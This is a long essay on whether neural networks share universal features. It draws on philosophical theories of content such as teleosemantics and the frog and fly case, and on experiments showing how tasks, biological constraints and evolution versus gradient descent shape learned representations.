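Even a perfect match between networks would not show what their shared states represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar relational structure can't explain why a state has one content rather than another, or what would make it a misrepresentation. Suppose the similarities between a set of states in each of two networks exactly mirror those between colours. The states might represent the colours of surfaces, the wavelengths of light or the ways people use colour words, and we could not tell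 which by comparing the distances between states in the two networks.

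## How purposes shape representations

Similarity between networks cannot settle what their states represent, so something else has to. One answer from philosophy is that a state's content depends on what the state is for. Purposes also provide an argument against a universal set of features:

1. A system keeps the distinctions that matter for what it does and discards others.
2. Different systems do different things.
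3. So different systems keep different distinctions, and no one set of features is correct for all of them.

Defenders of natural abstractions accept that an observer's situation affects which concepts it learns. The argument from purpose is stronger because two systems could receive the same data and still need different features, depending partly on how much each can store.

### One bit for two properties

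Suppose a system meets four kinds of item, all equally likely. They vary in colour, $c$, and size, $s$, and each property is either +1 or −1. The system can store one bit about each item, and must later estimate both properties from that bit. If $\hat{c}$ and $\hat{s}$ are its estimates, the cost of its errors is

$$w_c\,(c-\hat{c})^2 + w_s\,(s-\hat{s})^2,$$

where the weights $w_c$ and $w_s$ depend on what the system does. A bit splits the four items into two groups, and the best estimate of a property is its average within the group. There are only seven ways to make the split, so we can compare them all.

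| What the bit records | Average cost if colour errors cost 9 and size errors 1 | If colour errors cost 1 and size errors 9 | If both cost 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Size | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Whether colour and size have the same sign | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Whether it is one particular item (four ways) | 6.67 | 6.67 | 6.67 |

When colour errors carry a penalty of 9, storing colour is best. Swapping the colour and size penalties makes storing size best, although the items haven't changed. If both penalties are 5, storing colour and storing size are equally good, so the purpose doesn't determine which to store.

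With two bits, the system can identify every item, so the loss is zero whatever the weights are. The same information then serves both purposes. Purpose therefore determines what a system keeps only when capacity is short.

Purpose can still affect the format. Suppose an item's colour and size are each coded as +1 or −1. Two bits could record colour and size, or colour and whether the two signs match. Either pair identifies the item, but in the second pair, size is the product of the two values, and no weighted sum of them correlates with it. If the next stage must estimate size with a weighted sum, the first format gives the exact answer and the second is no help.

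One might object that colour and size were on the menu from the start, and the purpose merely chose between them. If all purposes chose from the same menu, the menu itself would be a universal set of features. But a purpose can also pick out a mixture. Let colour and size vary continuously and independently, each following a bell curve with variance 1, and let the system store one number, the item's position along an axis at an angle $\theta$ to the colour axis. It then knows nothing about the item's position along the perpendicular axis. With weights of 9 and 1, the average cost is

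$$9\sin^2\theta + \cos^2\theta = 1 + 8\sin^2\theta.$$

This is 1 for the colour axis, 5 for an axis halfway between colour and size, and 9 for the size axis. Now suppose the system picks fruit by ripeness, which shows equally in colour and size. The best axis is then at 45 degrees, and the system can store ripeness without storing colour or size separately.

The items in this example form a round cloud, so the data alone don't single out any axis. Neither principal component analysis nor a search for sparse directions would give a reason to prefer colour to ripeness. A purpose can therefore single out axes when the statistics of the world don't, and different purposes can single out different axes.

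### Room for mistakes

In the example, we know from the start what the stored number represents, but for a brain or a trained network, somebody has to explain why a state is about one thing rather than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains why a state can't simply represent whatever causes it. The cause of every apparent mistake would then become part of the state's content, so no state could ever be wrong. Suppose cats usually cause Joan to believe that a cat is present, but today a small fox does. Her belief would mean "a cat or a small fox is present", and she would be right.

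Interpretability researchers face the same problem when they label a latent. If a latent responds to horses and occasionally to cows at night, its activations fit both a horse detector that makes mistakes and a reliable detector of two things, horses and cows at night.

Teleosemantic theories hold that a representation's content depends on the functions of the systems that produce or use it. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping helped ancestral animals survive, so pumping is its function. A damaged heart has that function even if it can't perform it. In the same way, a state can have the function of registering cats and fail at it when a fox triggers it. Most of these theories ground functions in a history of natural selection, though many also count learning. Whether training gives an artificial network functions of its own is a further question.

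### What the frog's cells represent

The standard test case is a frog that catches flies by darting out its tongue at small, dark, moving things. Certain cells in the frog's retina fire when such a thing passes, and their firing triggers the strike. The firing might represent a fly, food, or just something small, dark and moving.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that we can't use a mechanism's function to determine whether the frog's neural firing represents flies or small, dark, moving things. Suppose that in the frog's environment all flies are small, dark, moving things, and vice versa. Snapping at one is then as useful as snapping at the other, and we can describe the function either way. The problem remains even if the two categories don't match exactly. The mechanism responded to small, dark things, and this response put flies in the frog's stomach, which nourished it and so helped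 it reproduce. Natural selection favoured the mechanism for this whole chain of effects, so it isn't obvious which link the firing represents.

Ruth Millikan looks at the system that uses the signal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of her theory, the tongue mechanism has the function of feeding the frog, and in the past it did this only when the signal coincided with food. On this view, the signal's content is that frog food is present. Karen Neander looks instead at the system that produces the signal. The frog's eye cannot detect nutritional value, and natural selection can't have favoured a sensitivity that no frog had, so she takes the content to be that something small, dark and moving is present.

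Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, combines the two sides by identifying the task a mechanism performs and asking which correlation most directly explains its success. The frog's task is to catch a fly at a particular place. Being small and dark does not make a fly nourishing, so those properties don't explain why the behaviour survived. The pattern of light on the retina explains the catch only indirectly, through its correlation with a fly. On this account, the frog represents something "flyish" at a particular location, and nothing settles whether that means a flying insect or a flying nutritious object.

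| Account | What the firing represents | Is it a mistake to snap at a small, dark, moving pellet? |
|---|---|---|
| Millikan | Frog food is here | Yes |
| Neander | Something small, dark and moving is here | No |
| Shea | Something flyish is at this location | Yes |

Neander's account allows for errors, as when a frog with brain damage snaps at an experimenter's hand. But Shea thinks it does a poor job of explaining why a toad fares badly in a place full of dark moving specks that aren't insects. Neander replies, in effect, that vision scientists need the visible properties to explain how the animal picks out its prey. So they disagree partly about whether attributing content should explain the animal's success in feeding itself or how its vision works.

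Paul Pietroski's imaginary creatures, the kimus, make the difference clearer. A mutation gives them an internal state that red things cause and that they enjoy. They climb hills to see the red sun, and this happens to keep them away from the snorfs that hunt in the valley. Millikan accepts that the state represents the absence of snorfs, although a kimu might never have seen a snorf and would walk up to a red flag planted among them. On Neander's account, the state represents red.

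Purposes can also make a representation's content differ from the most natural category in the environment. Shea describes a rainforest frog that spawns in small pools, nearly all of which are inside pitcher plants. The frog finds the pools by the plants' appearance, smell and usual locations. Shea holds that the frog represents water, because spawning in a pool somewhere else would not be a failure. The cues occur together because of the plant, so a theory on which states represent the source of such regularities would instead imply that the frog represents pitcher plants.

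### How much indeterminacy remains

Some philosophers, including Daniel Dennett, see no problem if the frog's firing has no fully determinate content. Shea agrees that we shouldn't expect a simple mechanism to distinguish flying insects from flying food, and argues that content becomes more determinate as systems grow more complex. For example, many animals can choose the larger of two collections. The internal states they use correlate with both the number of objects and their total surface area. If an animal has learned to use these states for many kinds of object, only the correlation with number explains its success across all of those kinds.

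In a system with many parts, the remaining uncertainties about what each part represents are also linked. Shea discusses a brain area that represents the main colour of a display in one context and its main direction of motion in another. One component could represent either that most dots are red or that the overall colour density is mostly red. Another represents what will earn a reward, which could also be about the number of dots or the colour density. Either reading is acceptable if it applies to both components, but mixing them gives a poor explanation of why the system makes the right choice.

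This suggests that researchers should test the labels of connected latents together, because two labels might each fit their own latent's activations but fail to explain the computation that connects the latents.

### The vehicle can be definite when the content is not

Millikan, Neander and Shea disagree about what the firing of the frog's cell represents, but they can all be talking about the same cell. This firing is the vehicle, the internal state that does the representing. A neuroscientist could record from the cell, stimulate it and trace its connections without taking a side in the dispute.

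The same distinction applies to words. The letters "barn" mean a farm building in English and a child in Swedish. Someone who didn't know which language a note was in could identify its letters but not be sure what they meant.

Shea gives three reasons for thinking that vehicles are real parts of a system and not merely a convenient way to summarise its behaviour:

- **Algorithms.** Two different procedures can produce the same outputs from the same inputs. Which one a system uses depends on the states it passes through.
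- **Errors.** Suppose a system registers the colour and motion of small patches and then combines them to work out how a whole object is moving. A mistake about a patch will tend to corrupt the later result. If information flows only forwards, a mistake about the object won't corrupt the patches.
- **Learning.** An animal exploring new territory learns places one at a time. This is easy to explain if it gains separate internal states for them, and harder if content is only a summary of its overall behaviour.

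Researchers can look for all three patterns in an artificial network by changing a state, seeing which later states go wrong, and comparing the results with a proposed algorithm's predictions. They can do this without settling whether the state represents flies or food.

Whether a network has one correct set of directions (the vehicles of representation) is a separate question from whether people can accurately label what each direction represents (its content). The set could be unique even if several labels fit some of the directions equally well.

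Vehicles aren't completely independent of purposes, however. Shea notes that the same pattern of firing can represent a place during one task and a past event during another, because the brain processes it differently. A single vehicle for one task can even divide into several for another. Bushnaq's network of animals would be similar, since one part reads "elephant" as a unit while another reads only furriness. There is still a fact about what each part reads, but a single list of vehicles might have to include both the compound and its components, in which case the list would not be atomic.

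The argument that vehicles are real doesn't show which states they are either. Experiments are needed to determine whether a sparse autoencoder's latents are the states that a network actually computes with.

### When the purpose is accuracy

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, defends a version of teleosemantics in which a symbol represents whatever some process has optimised it to reflect accurately.

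Demski's version explains why representation goes in only one direction. Mutual information is symmetric, so a map of Paris carries exactly as much information about the city as the city carries about the map. The map is about Paris, and not the other way round, because the mapmaker adjusted the map to fit the city. The account also doesn't need a reader inside the system who already understands the map, since an optimisation process can make the adjustments without understanding anything.

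Demski's account also allows many beliefs to be wrong at once. Somebody whose captors blindfolded them and drove them to Paris might think they are in London and have detailed but false beliefs about the streets around them. If beliefs meant whatever best fitted the surroundings, it would be hard to explain how so many could be false. Demski instead ties their meaning to what the person's mind was trying to track.

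This version gives weaker support to the argument against shared features, because Demski regards accuracy as a subgoal useful for many other goals. A burglar and a locksmith want different things, but both benefit from accurate beliefs about locks, and they might divide locks into the same kinds. Systems with different final goals will need different features only where they have to be accurate about different things, or where they lack the capacity to be accurate about everything.

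### The Umwelt representation hypothesis

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the word *Umwelt* for the world as a particular kind of organism perceives it. A bee, for example, sees ultraviolet markings on flowers that people can't see, but it can't see red. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) argues that a system's Umwelt determines its representations, and that two systems have similar representations to the extent that they developed under similar constraints. These constraints include an animal's surroundings, senses, body, goals and energy supply, or an artificial network's architecture, training data and objective.

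The Umwelt hypothesis predicts that systems will differ in systematic and useful ways. The Platonic representation hypothesis, by contrast, holds that capable systems approach a single best model of reality. If that fully explained their representations, the differences between systems should mostly be errors particular to each one.

Many differences between species fit the prediction. Mantis shrimps have sixteen types of light receptor, compared with three in humans. Bogong moths have visual neurons that act as a star compass, and migratory birds sense the Earth's magnetic field. Limited capacity also matters, because people would need a brain about ten times the size to process their whole field of view as sharply as its centre. Sharp vision is worth the extra processing for some hunters, while an animal that mainly has to notice an approaching predator may do better with a fast, blurry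 signal.

Visual representations also differ between people with different experience. Learning to read can produce a specialised area in a person's visual cortex, and studies have reported similar effects from extensive experience with Pokémon or cars. People also represent familiar faces differently from unfamiliar ones. Most neural network image classifiers rely heavily on texture, while people rely more on overall shape.

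Bosch and colleagues argue from a review of existing work rather than a new experiment. The evidence convincingly shows that useful differences exist, but it doesn't isolate the effect of purpose. A mantis shrimp's extra receptors change the information that reaches its brain, so its representations would probably differ from ours even if it had the same goals. A Pokémon enthusiast differs from other people in which pictures they have seen, as well as in how much they care about them. Bosch and colleagues also count differences between networks with different random starting weights as systematic. Those networks can have the same objective, data and architecture, so their differences are better evidence that training has several solutions than that each network has adapted to a purpose.

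The hypothesis doesn't exclude universal features. Sight, touch, whiskers and echolocation can all reveal a solid obstacle, so most animals that move around may represent obstacles in some form. Bosch and colleagues would explain this by overlapping needs, while the Platonic hypothesis would explain it by the structure of the world. The two explanations are hard to separate when every animal studied has to avoid obstacles.

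### Training networks on different tasks

Isolating the effect of purpose requires keeping the inputs the same and changing only the task. Hermann and Lampinen did this in *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), using artificial images in which shape, texture and colour varied independently. They trained two kinds of image classifier to identify one of these properties, then used linear probes to test which properties the upper layers still contained.

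The networks already contained a lot of information about the images before training. In a related set of images, each showing a large letter made of small copies of another letter, a probe on an untrained network's last convolutional layer could identify either letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing. Training a network to classify images by one property made that property easier to decode, unless a probe could already decode it perfectly. It made the other properties harder to decode, but probes still did better than chance.

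The first step of the argument is therefore roughly right for these networks. They strengthened the distinctions that mattered for the task and weakened the others without completely discarding them.

Hermann and Lampinen also compared the distances between images in different networks' representations. Two networks trained on different tasks were less similar to each other than either was to an untrained network. Networks trained on the same task were usually much more alike, though how much more depended on the task.

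| Pair of networks | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Both trained on shape | 0.624 |
| Both trained on texture | 0.408 |
| Both untrained | 0.619 |

Two networks trained to recognise texture were less alike than two untrained networks. Training networks for the same purpose therefore doesn't guarantee that they will develop the same representation, particularly when the task is hard.

A network's purpose also doesn't determine which of several useful features it will learn. When colour and shape both predicted the right answer perfectly, the networks mostly represented colour, and when shape and texture both did, they mostly represented shape. In both cases, the dominant property was the one that was easier to read from the untrained network. In some layers, training made the other property harder to read, even though it predicted the answer equally well.

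In another experiment, small networks learned to predict a label from two features of a list of 32 binary numbers, one easy and one hard. A single weighted sum could extract the easy feature, while the hard one required a nonlinear calculation. The networks relied more on the easy feature when it matched the label 80% of the time, even though the hard one matched it 90% of the time. A network that represented only what best served its task would have relied on the hard feature.

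### Features with equal roles

In those experiments, features competed to predict the same answer. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) removed the competition by giving each feature its own output. They trained one small network to output both an easy feature, the value of a single input, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned to output both perfectly on new examples.

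The easy and hard features were equally necessary, so they should have been about equally strong if purpose alone set a feature's strength. The researchers measured strength as the share of variation in the last hidden layer that they could predict from a feature's value. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in these experiments the share was more than 50% for the easy feature and about 5% for the hard one. The easy feature also kept growing stronger long after the network had mastered it.

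Part of the gap came from the order of learning. Networks learn easy features first, and whatever they learn first tends to stay stronger. Training a network on the hard feature before introducing the easy one narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

The rest came from the number of ways to compute a hard feature. For example, a network can work out whether exactly one of $X$ and $Y$ is true in two ways:

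- check that at least one is true and that they are not both true;
- check for "$X$ without $Y$" and for "$Y$ without $X$", and accept either.

The answers are identical but the intermediate features differ, so even an exact specification of what a network must do can leave them undetermined. The gap disappeared when the researchers counted every pattern of the relevant inputs as part of the hard feature and also trained that feature first.

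Features present in 50% of the training examples were also represented more strongly than equally difficult ones present in 10%. In transformers that output several features in sequence, the earlier ones were generally stronger. But easier features didn't always end up stronger than harder ones. ResNets, a type of image network, represented shape more strongly than colour in some tasks, although colour was easier to learn. Small networks trained with the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, represented the hard feature slightly more strongly than the easy one.

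A weakly represented feature can still have a specific causal role in a network. In the 2024 experiments, Lampinen and colleagues moved the activation vector along the direction for each feature. They could reverse the network's answer about the hard feature on every input without changing its answer about the easy one, unless they made an extremely large change. They could also reverse the answer about the easy feature without changing the answer about the hard one. A researcher who looked only for large effects could easily miss the weaker direction. For example, keeping only the two strongest principal components preserved the easy feature perfectly but reduced accuracy on the hard one to chance.

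This also complicates the evidence for convergence. In the 2025 paper's comparisons, a network trained on both features looks very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. Networks trained only on hard features can even look less like each other than like networks doing easier tasks. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that separate systems might seem to converge because the easiest features dominate their representations, whether or not those features matter most. They also consider the more optimistic possibility that learning does force systems towards similar solutions.

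### What different purposes rule out

The controlled experiments support a modest version of the argument. Networks that use the same inputs for different tasks come to represent different features strongly. This is evidence against a single basis that is correct for every possible system, especially when capacity is limited.

The fact that systems with different purposes should represent different things doesn't count against a determinate basis within one network. In the one-bit example, storing colour is the only best choice when the weights are 9 and 1, even if another system should store size. Purposes can also help make a basis unique, as when ripeness determines an axis that the data leave open. The problems for uniqueness are ties and alternative ways to compute the same answer.

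The argument also does not rule out shared features among systems with similar purposes. Language models all begin by learning to predict the next piece of text, which should require many of the same distinctions. But needing the same distinctions does not guarantee that networks will store them in the same form. The 2025 paper gives the extreme case of homomorphic encryption, a technique for calculating with encrypted data without decrypting it. Two systems could perform the same calculation, one on plain data and the other on encrypted data, and the second would have no easily readable representation of anything it was working on. Learning is unlikely to produce such a system because calculating this way is too slow for most uses.

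A defender of universal features might reply that capacity is only a temporary limit, because a large enough network could keep every distinction any system needs, just as two bits are enough for both colour and size. Bosch and colleagues expect that a model combining all Umwelten in this way would still have to select what is relevant to a particular situation, and that only parts of it would resemble any one organism.

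The combined model would also be unlikely to yield a single dictionary of atomic features. If it served fruit pickers as well as systems that use colour and size separately, it might represent ripeness, colour and size, even though any two of these determine the third. This list could be complete and widely useful, but it would include both compounds and their parts, and the combined purpose would not make any of the three more basic than the others.

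It is an open question whether current language models have so little capacity that they must choose what to represent. Superposition suggests that they have more to represent than they have dimensions, which would force some compromise. One could test whether this scarcity is what makes purposes matter by training networks of several widths on the same text with two different objectives. If it is, what the networks represent should differ most between objectives when they are narrow, and less as they get wider.

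## How evolved and trained systems differ

In Hermann and Lampinen's experiments, a network's purpose was the task they had given it. Most teleosemantic theories hold that the cells in a frog's eye get their function from natural selection. A language model has no such history, but it has a loss function, developers with their own aims and usually several stages of training that reward different things. These can imply different functions for the same internal state. A system's history may also affect its internal organisation, whatever its states represent. Some researchers suspect that evolution can produce cleaner features than ordinary gradient descent does.

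### Whether training gives a network functions

Natural selection needs a population whose members vary and reproduce at different rates. Gradient descent usually adjusts a single network, changing every weight slightly to reduce the error, so no competing variants are eliminated. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Goldstein and Levinstein nonetheless treat training as a form of artificial selection. On their view, the function of a configuration of weights depends on its role in minimising the loss, much as a heart's function depends on what helped hearts survive.

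Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that the comparison with selection may not matter, because on some leading theories, including Shea's, learning is enough to give a system functions. They find it harder to say which functions training gives a network. A model that only learns to predict the next token succeeds when it predicts what the text says, whether or not the text is true. If the text says that Lyon is the capital of France, then "Lyon" is the right prediction. They call next-token prediction the model's proximate function, and look for ultimate functions that it serves.

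Their best candidate comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and further training pushes the first model towards answers the second predicts people will rank highly. The ranking instructions usually favour truthful answers, so on this view the model acquires the function of producing true statements, and a false statement counts as a failure. The model can have this function even if it often fails, just as prey animals' responses can have the function of detecting predators even though the animals frequently react when none are there.

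More tentatively, they suggest that predicting text can be enough in narrow domains. A model trained on transcripts of the board game Othello predicts them best by computing which moves are legal, so tracking legal moves may become one of its functions. By the same reasoning, CLIP, which learns to match photographs with captions, has no function that involves the world, even though its inputs include pictures of the world.

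One could object that people reward what they believe, not what is true, so the function of the model's states might only be to satisfy the rater. As with the frog and the fly, the history of rewards doesn't determine whether the states are supposed to track truth or approval, because the two coincide in most training examples.

If human feedback creates new functions, what a state represents could change while the state itself stays the same. Suppose pretraining produces a direction for Paris, and later training barely alters it. The direction might at first represent only something about texts that mention Paris, and after the later training represent something about the city. A sparse autoencoder would find the same latent both times.

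Reinforcement learning may also create a different kind of system from supervised learning, which corrects each output against a given answer. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, while those trained by supervised learning are not. Both kinds of system learn to produce particular outputs in response to particular inputs, but only reinforcement learning is sensitive to how useful an output is as a means to something else.

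*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) bases functions on people's purposes rather than on training history. Networks are artefacts, so on this account a network's function is whatever people design, deploy or use it to do, even if it was trained on a different task. A component's function is whatever it does that contributes to this. One objection, raised by Hurshman in 2024, is that engineers have no beliefs about the components of an opaque network and so can't intend anything for them. The paper replies by comparing these components to minerals in Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form plates that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know about these plates, but forming them was arguably still the minerals' function, since it helped the concrete do what its makers wanted.

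Deployment functions suit much interpretability work, because researchers usually want to know how a component helps or hinders the tasks people now use a model for. But the same weights could run a translation service and a spam filter, and a latent might then have a different content in each. It is also unclear how to treat a component that supports deception. Nobody deploys a model to be deceived by it, so supporting deception would not be the component's deployment function. It could be the component's function on a training-based account, if deceptive answers had earned rewards.

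In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) list three possible sources of an AI system's purpose without choosing among them: its designers' intentions, some equivalent of survival for the system, and the goals of the people and the system taken as a whole. They also discuss Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact copy of a person that forms by chance and so has no evolutionary history. The equivalent for neural networks would be a file of random numbers that happened to match a trained model's weights. On a strictly historical account of representation, the states of a network using those weights would represent nothing, even though it would give the same answers as the trained model.

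The two models would also have identical activation vectors, so any dictionary that fitted one would fit the other. The dispute about functions is therefore about what a network's features represent, not about the activation patterns that represent it.

Elber-Dorozko points out in *How etiology does, and how it should, shape modeling choices in neuroscience* that not everything a system does is a function. Training can reliably produce a structure that has no function. The outlier coordinates that Adam produces in language models seem to be a side effect of this kind, like the thumping of a heart, since models without them perform just as well.

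### Energy, wiring and changing goals

History also matters because systems develop under different conditions. In a brain, activity uses energy, connections take up space and material, and a neuron's firing rate can't be negative. Most trained networks have a fixed architecture, one objective at a time, and no penalty on activity.

The need to save energy and the fact that firing rates can't be negative can together favour neurons that each respond to one feature. Suppose two neurons have to represent two independent features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which each vary evenly between −1 and 1. Each neuron needs a baseline high enough to keep its lowest firing rate at zero. If each neuron represents one feature, the rates are $x_1 + 1$ and $x_2 + 1$. If we measure energy use by the average squared rate, each neuron uses $\tfrac{1}{3} + 1$, for a total of 2.67.

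If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, the neurons represent $0.71\,(x_1 + x_2)$ and $0.71\,(x_2 - x_1)$. Both can fall as low as −1.41, so each neuron needs a baseline of 1.41, which makes its mean squared firing rate $\tfrac{1}{3} + 2$. The total for the two neurons is 4.67. Both codes carry the same information, but the mixed code has a much higher total, solely because firing rates cannot be negative.

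Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2023) prove a general result of this kind in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*. If neurons can't have negative activity, and both activity and connection strengths are penalized, then neurons tend to become selective for single factors of the task. The same theory predicts mixed responses when the factors are entangled. In the example, suppose that large values of one feature occur only with small values of the other, so that $|x_1| + |x_2|$ never exceeds 1. The mixed neurons then need a baseline of only 0.71, compared with 1 for the separate ones, so mixing incurs the smaller penalty.

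Pressure to limit wiring works in a similar direction. If 100 features lie along the axes of 100 neurons, a cell that uses one feature needs one connection. After a random rotation, it would need a connection to nearly every neuron. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) evolved small simulated networks, selecting some only for performance and others for performance and less wiring. The networks selected for less wiring were significantly more modular, meaning that they split into groups of units with few links between the groups, and they also adapted faster to new tasks.

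Changing goals can also produce modularity, even without a penalty on connections. In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005), Kashtan and Alon evolved logic circuits and small neural networks while repeatedly switching between goals that combined the same subproblems in different ways. For example, a circuit might first have to compute whether $X$ differs from $Y$ *and* $Z$ differs from $W$, and later whether *either* pair differs. A circuit that computes the two comparisons separately only has to change its last step when the goal changes. Circuits evolved this way became modular and adapted quickly to each switch, while a constant goal usually produced circuits with no clear modules.

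Neither of these experiments shows that evolution gives each neuron a single meaning. A module for comparing $X$ and $Y$ could contain several neurons that all respond to both, as in the invented layer whose neurons came in groups of four. Modularity narrows down which features a neuron might be mixing, but the neuron may still respond to more than one.

An animal must also rebuild its brain in each generation from a small genome. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, while a human brain has about 100 trillion connections, so the genome supplies less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per connection. It therefore has to reuse instructions, as when one set of genes guides the growth of both hands. A trained network's weights need no such compression, and ordinary training works best with spare parameters. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation*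 (2025) describes standard networks as large collections of uniform units with far more parameters than their tasks need, and attributes this to gradient descent, which can otherwise get stuck in poor solutions. A small genome can encourage symmetry and repetition in a brain's overall layout, but it can't specify individual features, and it leaves much of the detail to learning.

Animals also act, and their actions affect what they sense next and whether they survive. Giving a network a body doesn't by itself put it under the same pressure. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss SayCan, in which a language model breaks a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot. The model wasn't trained on whether the robot succeeded, so the robot's experience didn't influence the model's features. An agent in a simulated room that learns the names of objects and earns rewards for picking up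 the right one is under some of that pressure, even though it has no physical body.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares evolved and trained features most directly. Its evolved networks come from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 images, picked one or more as parents, and received a new generation of slightly altered offspring. Visitors could also continue from images that others had published. They didn't have to aim for a particular picture, and a lineage that began as an egg might end up as a teapot.

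A separate small network draws each picture. It takes a pixel's position and distance from the centre, and outputs a colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the whole picture. It also produces an image of each hidden unit's activity across the pixels, so one can see the unit's response to all the inputs at once, which is impossible for a language model.

One lineage led to a picture of a nearly symmetrical skull. Kumar and colleagues converted the irregular network that produced it into standard layers that perform exactly the same computation. They then trained a second network with the same layers, starting from random weights, to reproduce the picture. After 100,000 steps of gradient descent, the two skulls looked identical.

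The hidden units of the evolved and trained networks differed. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and it had separate units for the outline of the skull, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The whole evolved network contained only 24 distinct patterns. Most units in the trained network showed irregular, finely textured patterns, and the two sides of the skull became symmetrical only at the output, after 12 layers.

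Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that separate parts of the network handle what could be a single regularity, such as the two matching sides of the skull, and "entangled" means that things that should be independent affect each other. They call the opposite ideal a unified factored representation.

To test whether these differences matter, Kumar and colleagues changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved skull network, one weight opened and closed the mouth and another made an eye wink. In an evolved apple network, a single weight swung the stem from side to side. In the trained networks, changing a weight mostly smeared the image or broke its symmetry. Kumar and colleagues tried to print representative examples that showed both kinds of network at their best, and they also published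 the full set.

Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network has features as tidy as the evolved network's along other axes. Its principal components looked only slightly more orderly. They also varied weights along random directions, which is equivalent to varying a single weight after a random rotation. The evolved network's skull still changed in sensible ways, while the trained network's skull still lost its shape.

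A simpler argument shows that no rotation could make every unit in the layer symmetrical. Any weighted sum of symmetrical patterns is symmetrical, so if such a rotation existed, the original units would have been symmetrical too, and they weren't. This argument doesn't apply to the separation of eyes, nose and mouth. A special rotation might separate those, and sampling random directions would be very unlikely to find it.

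The result is a counterexample to the idea that a system's behaviour determines its features. The two networks have the same architecture and give nearly the same output for every pixel, yet their units have little in common. This doesn't contradict the contravariance theorems, which apply to networks with few spare units, because a network that can draw the skull with 24 patterns has many.

### Four differences besides evolution

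The two skull networks differ in several ways besides how they were made, so we can't conclude from them that evolution makes clean features and gradient descent makes messy ones.

- **Size.** The networks are tiny and each learns a single picture. A network that had to draw thousands of different skulls might find it worthwhile to represent symmetry once. Kumar and colleagues suggest this experiment themselves.
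- **Human selection.** Visitors picked the parents, and people like symmetry and recognisable shapes. They also chose among mutated offspring, so they tended to keep lineages in which a small change to the weights did something interesting, which is close to what the weight tests measure.
- **Growth.** Picbreeder's algorithm starts with very small networks and adds units gradually. A single early unit can make everything built on it symmetrical. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th steps, long before anything resembled a skull.
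- **An open-ended search.** The skull was nobody's target. Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment by Woolley and Stanley (2011), who used the same kind of evolutionary algorithm but made an existing Picbreeder image the fixed goal. The resulting networks had many more units and connections than the originals.

Woolley and Stanley's experiment is the most informative of these comparisons because it keeps the evolutionary algorithm but removes the open-ended search. It produced larger networks, which suggests that evolution with a fixed goal has some of the same problems as gradient descent. This evidence is indirect, since larger networks aren't necessarily fractured. The experiment also removed the human selectors, so we can't tell which change mattered.

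Activation functions are a less likely explanation. The evolved networks use functions such as sines and bell curves, which easily produce repetition and symmetry, but the trained network had these too. Networks with ordinary ReLU units also learned irregular patterns. Giving gradient descent the evolved network's original sparse wiring was not enough either, since all three training runs got stuck before they could draw the skull.

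The evidence that large language models are fractured is weaker. Kumar and colleagues found that GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers but not 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, which suggests that it had separate procedures for adding different things. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. Kumar and colleagues reply that better training data could hide a fracture without repairing it, just as a network can draw a perfect skull and still be fractured. They also cite an analysis of a model trained on Othello, which appeared to update its record of the board with many narrow rules, each for a particular move and arrangement of pieces.

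Looking inside a model is a better test than looking for inconsistent answers, and for addition the result is more encouraging. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B uses the same small group of neurons to add months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. A fractured network should not show this kind of reuse. Large models may well be unified in some areas and fractured in others, perhaps depending on how much training data covers each.

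### Training for regular units

If open-ended evolution were necessary for tidy units, no change to the loss function would produce them. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, show that a change to the loss can help. They train a second network, an autoencoder, alongside the main one. It takes the activations of a hidden unit across all the inputs, compresses them to two numbers and tries to rebuild them. The main network then minimises

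$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{Kn}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert \hat{r}_k - r_k \rVert^2,$$

where $r_k$ lists the activations of unit $k$ on $n$ inputs, $\hat{r}_k$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction, $K$ is the number of units and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the extra term. Regular patterns are easier to compress, so this term pushes units towards them. Each unit's activations have a fixed average size, which stops the network from lowering the loss by simply making them smaller.

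The autoencoder trains only on the activations it already reconstructs best. Otherwise it would get better at reconstructing irregular patterns, which would weaken the pressure on the main network to drop them. Another version compresses a whole layer's activations one input at a time, which is more practical for large sets of inputs.

Sheppard and colleagues trained networks to draw a Picbreeder butterfly. With the extra term, more of the units were symmetrical and followed the shape of the wings. The improvement varied with the random seed, and the networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. Compressing each unit separately produced many redundant units, while compressing whole layers produced units that emphasised the butterfly's outline. So gradient descent can find more regular units without human selection or a growing network, but different sets of regular units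 can draw the same butterfly.

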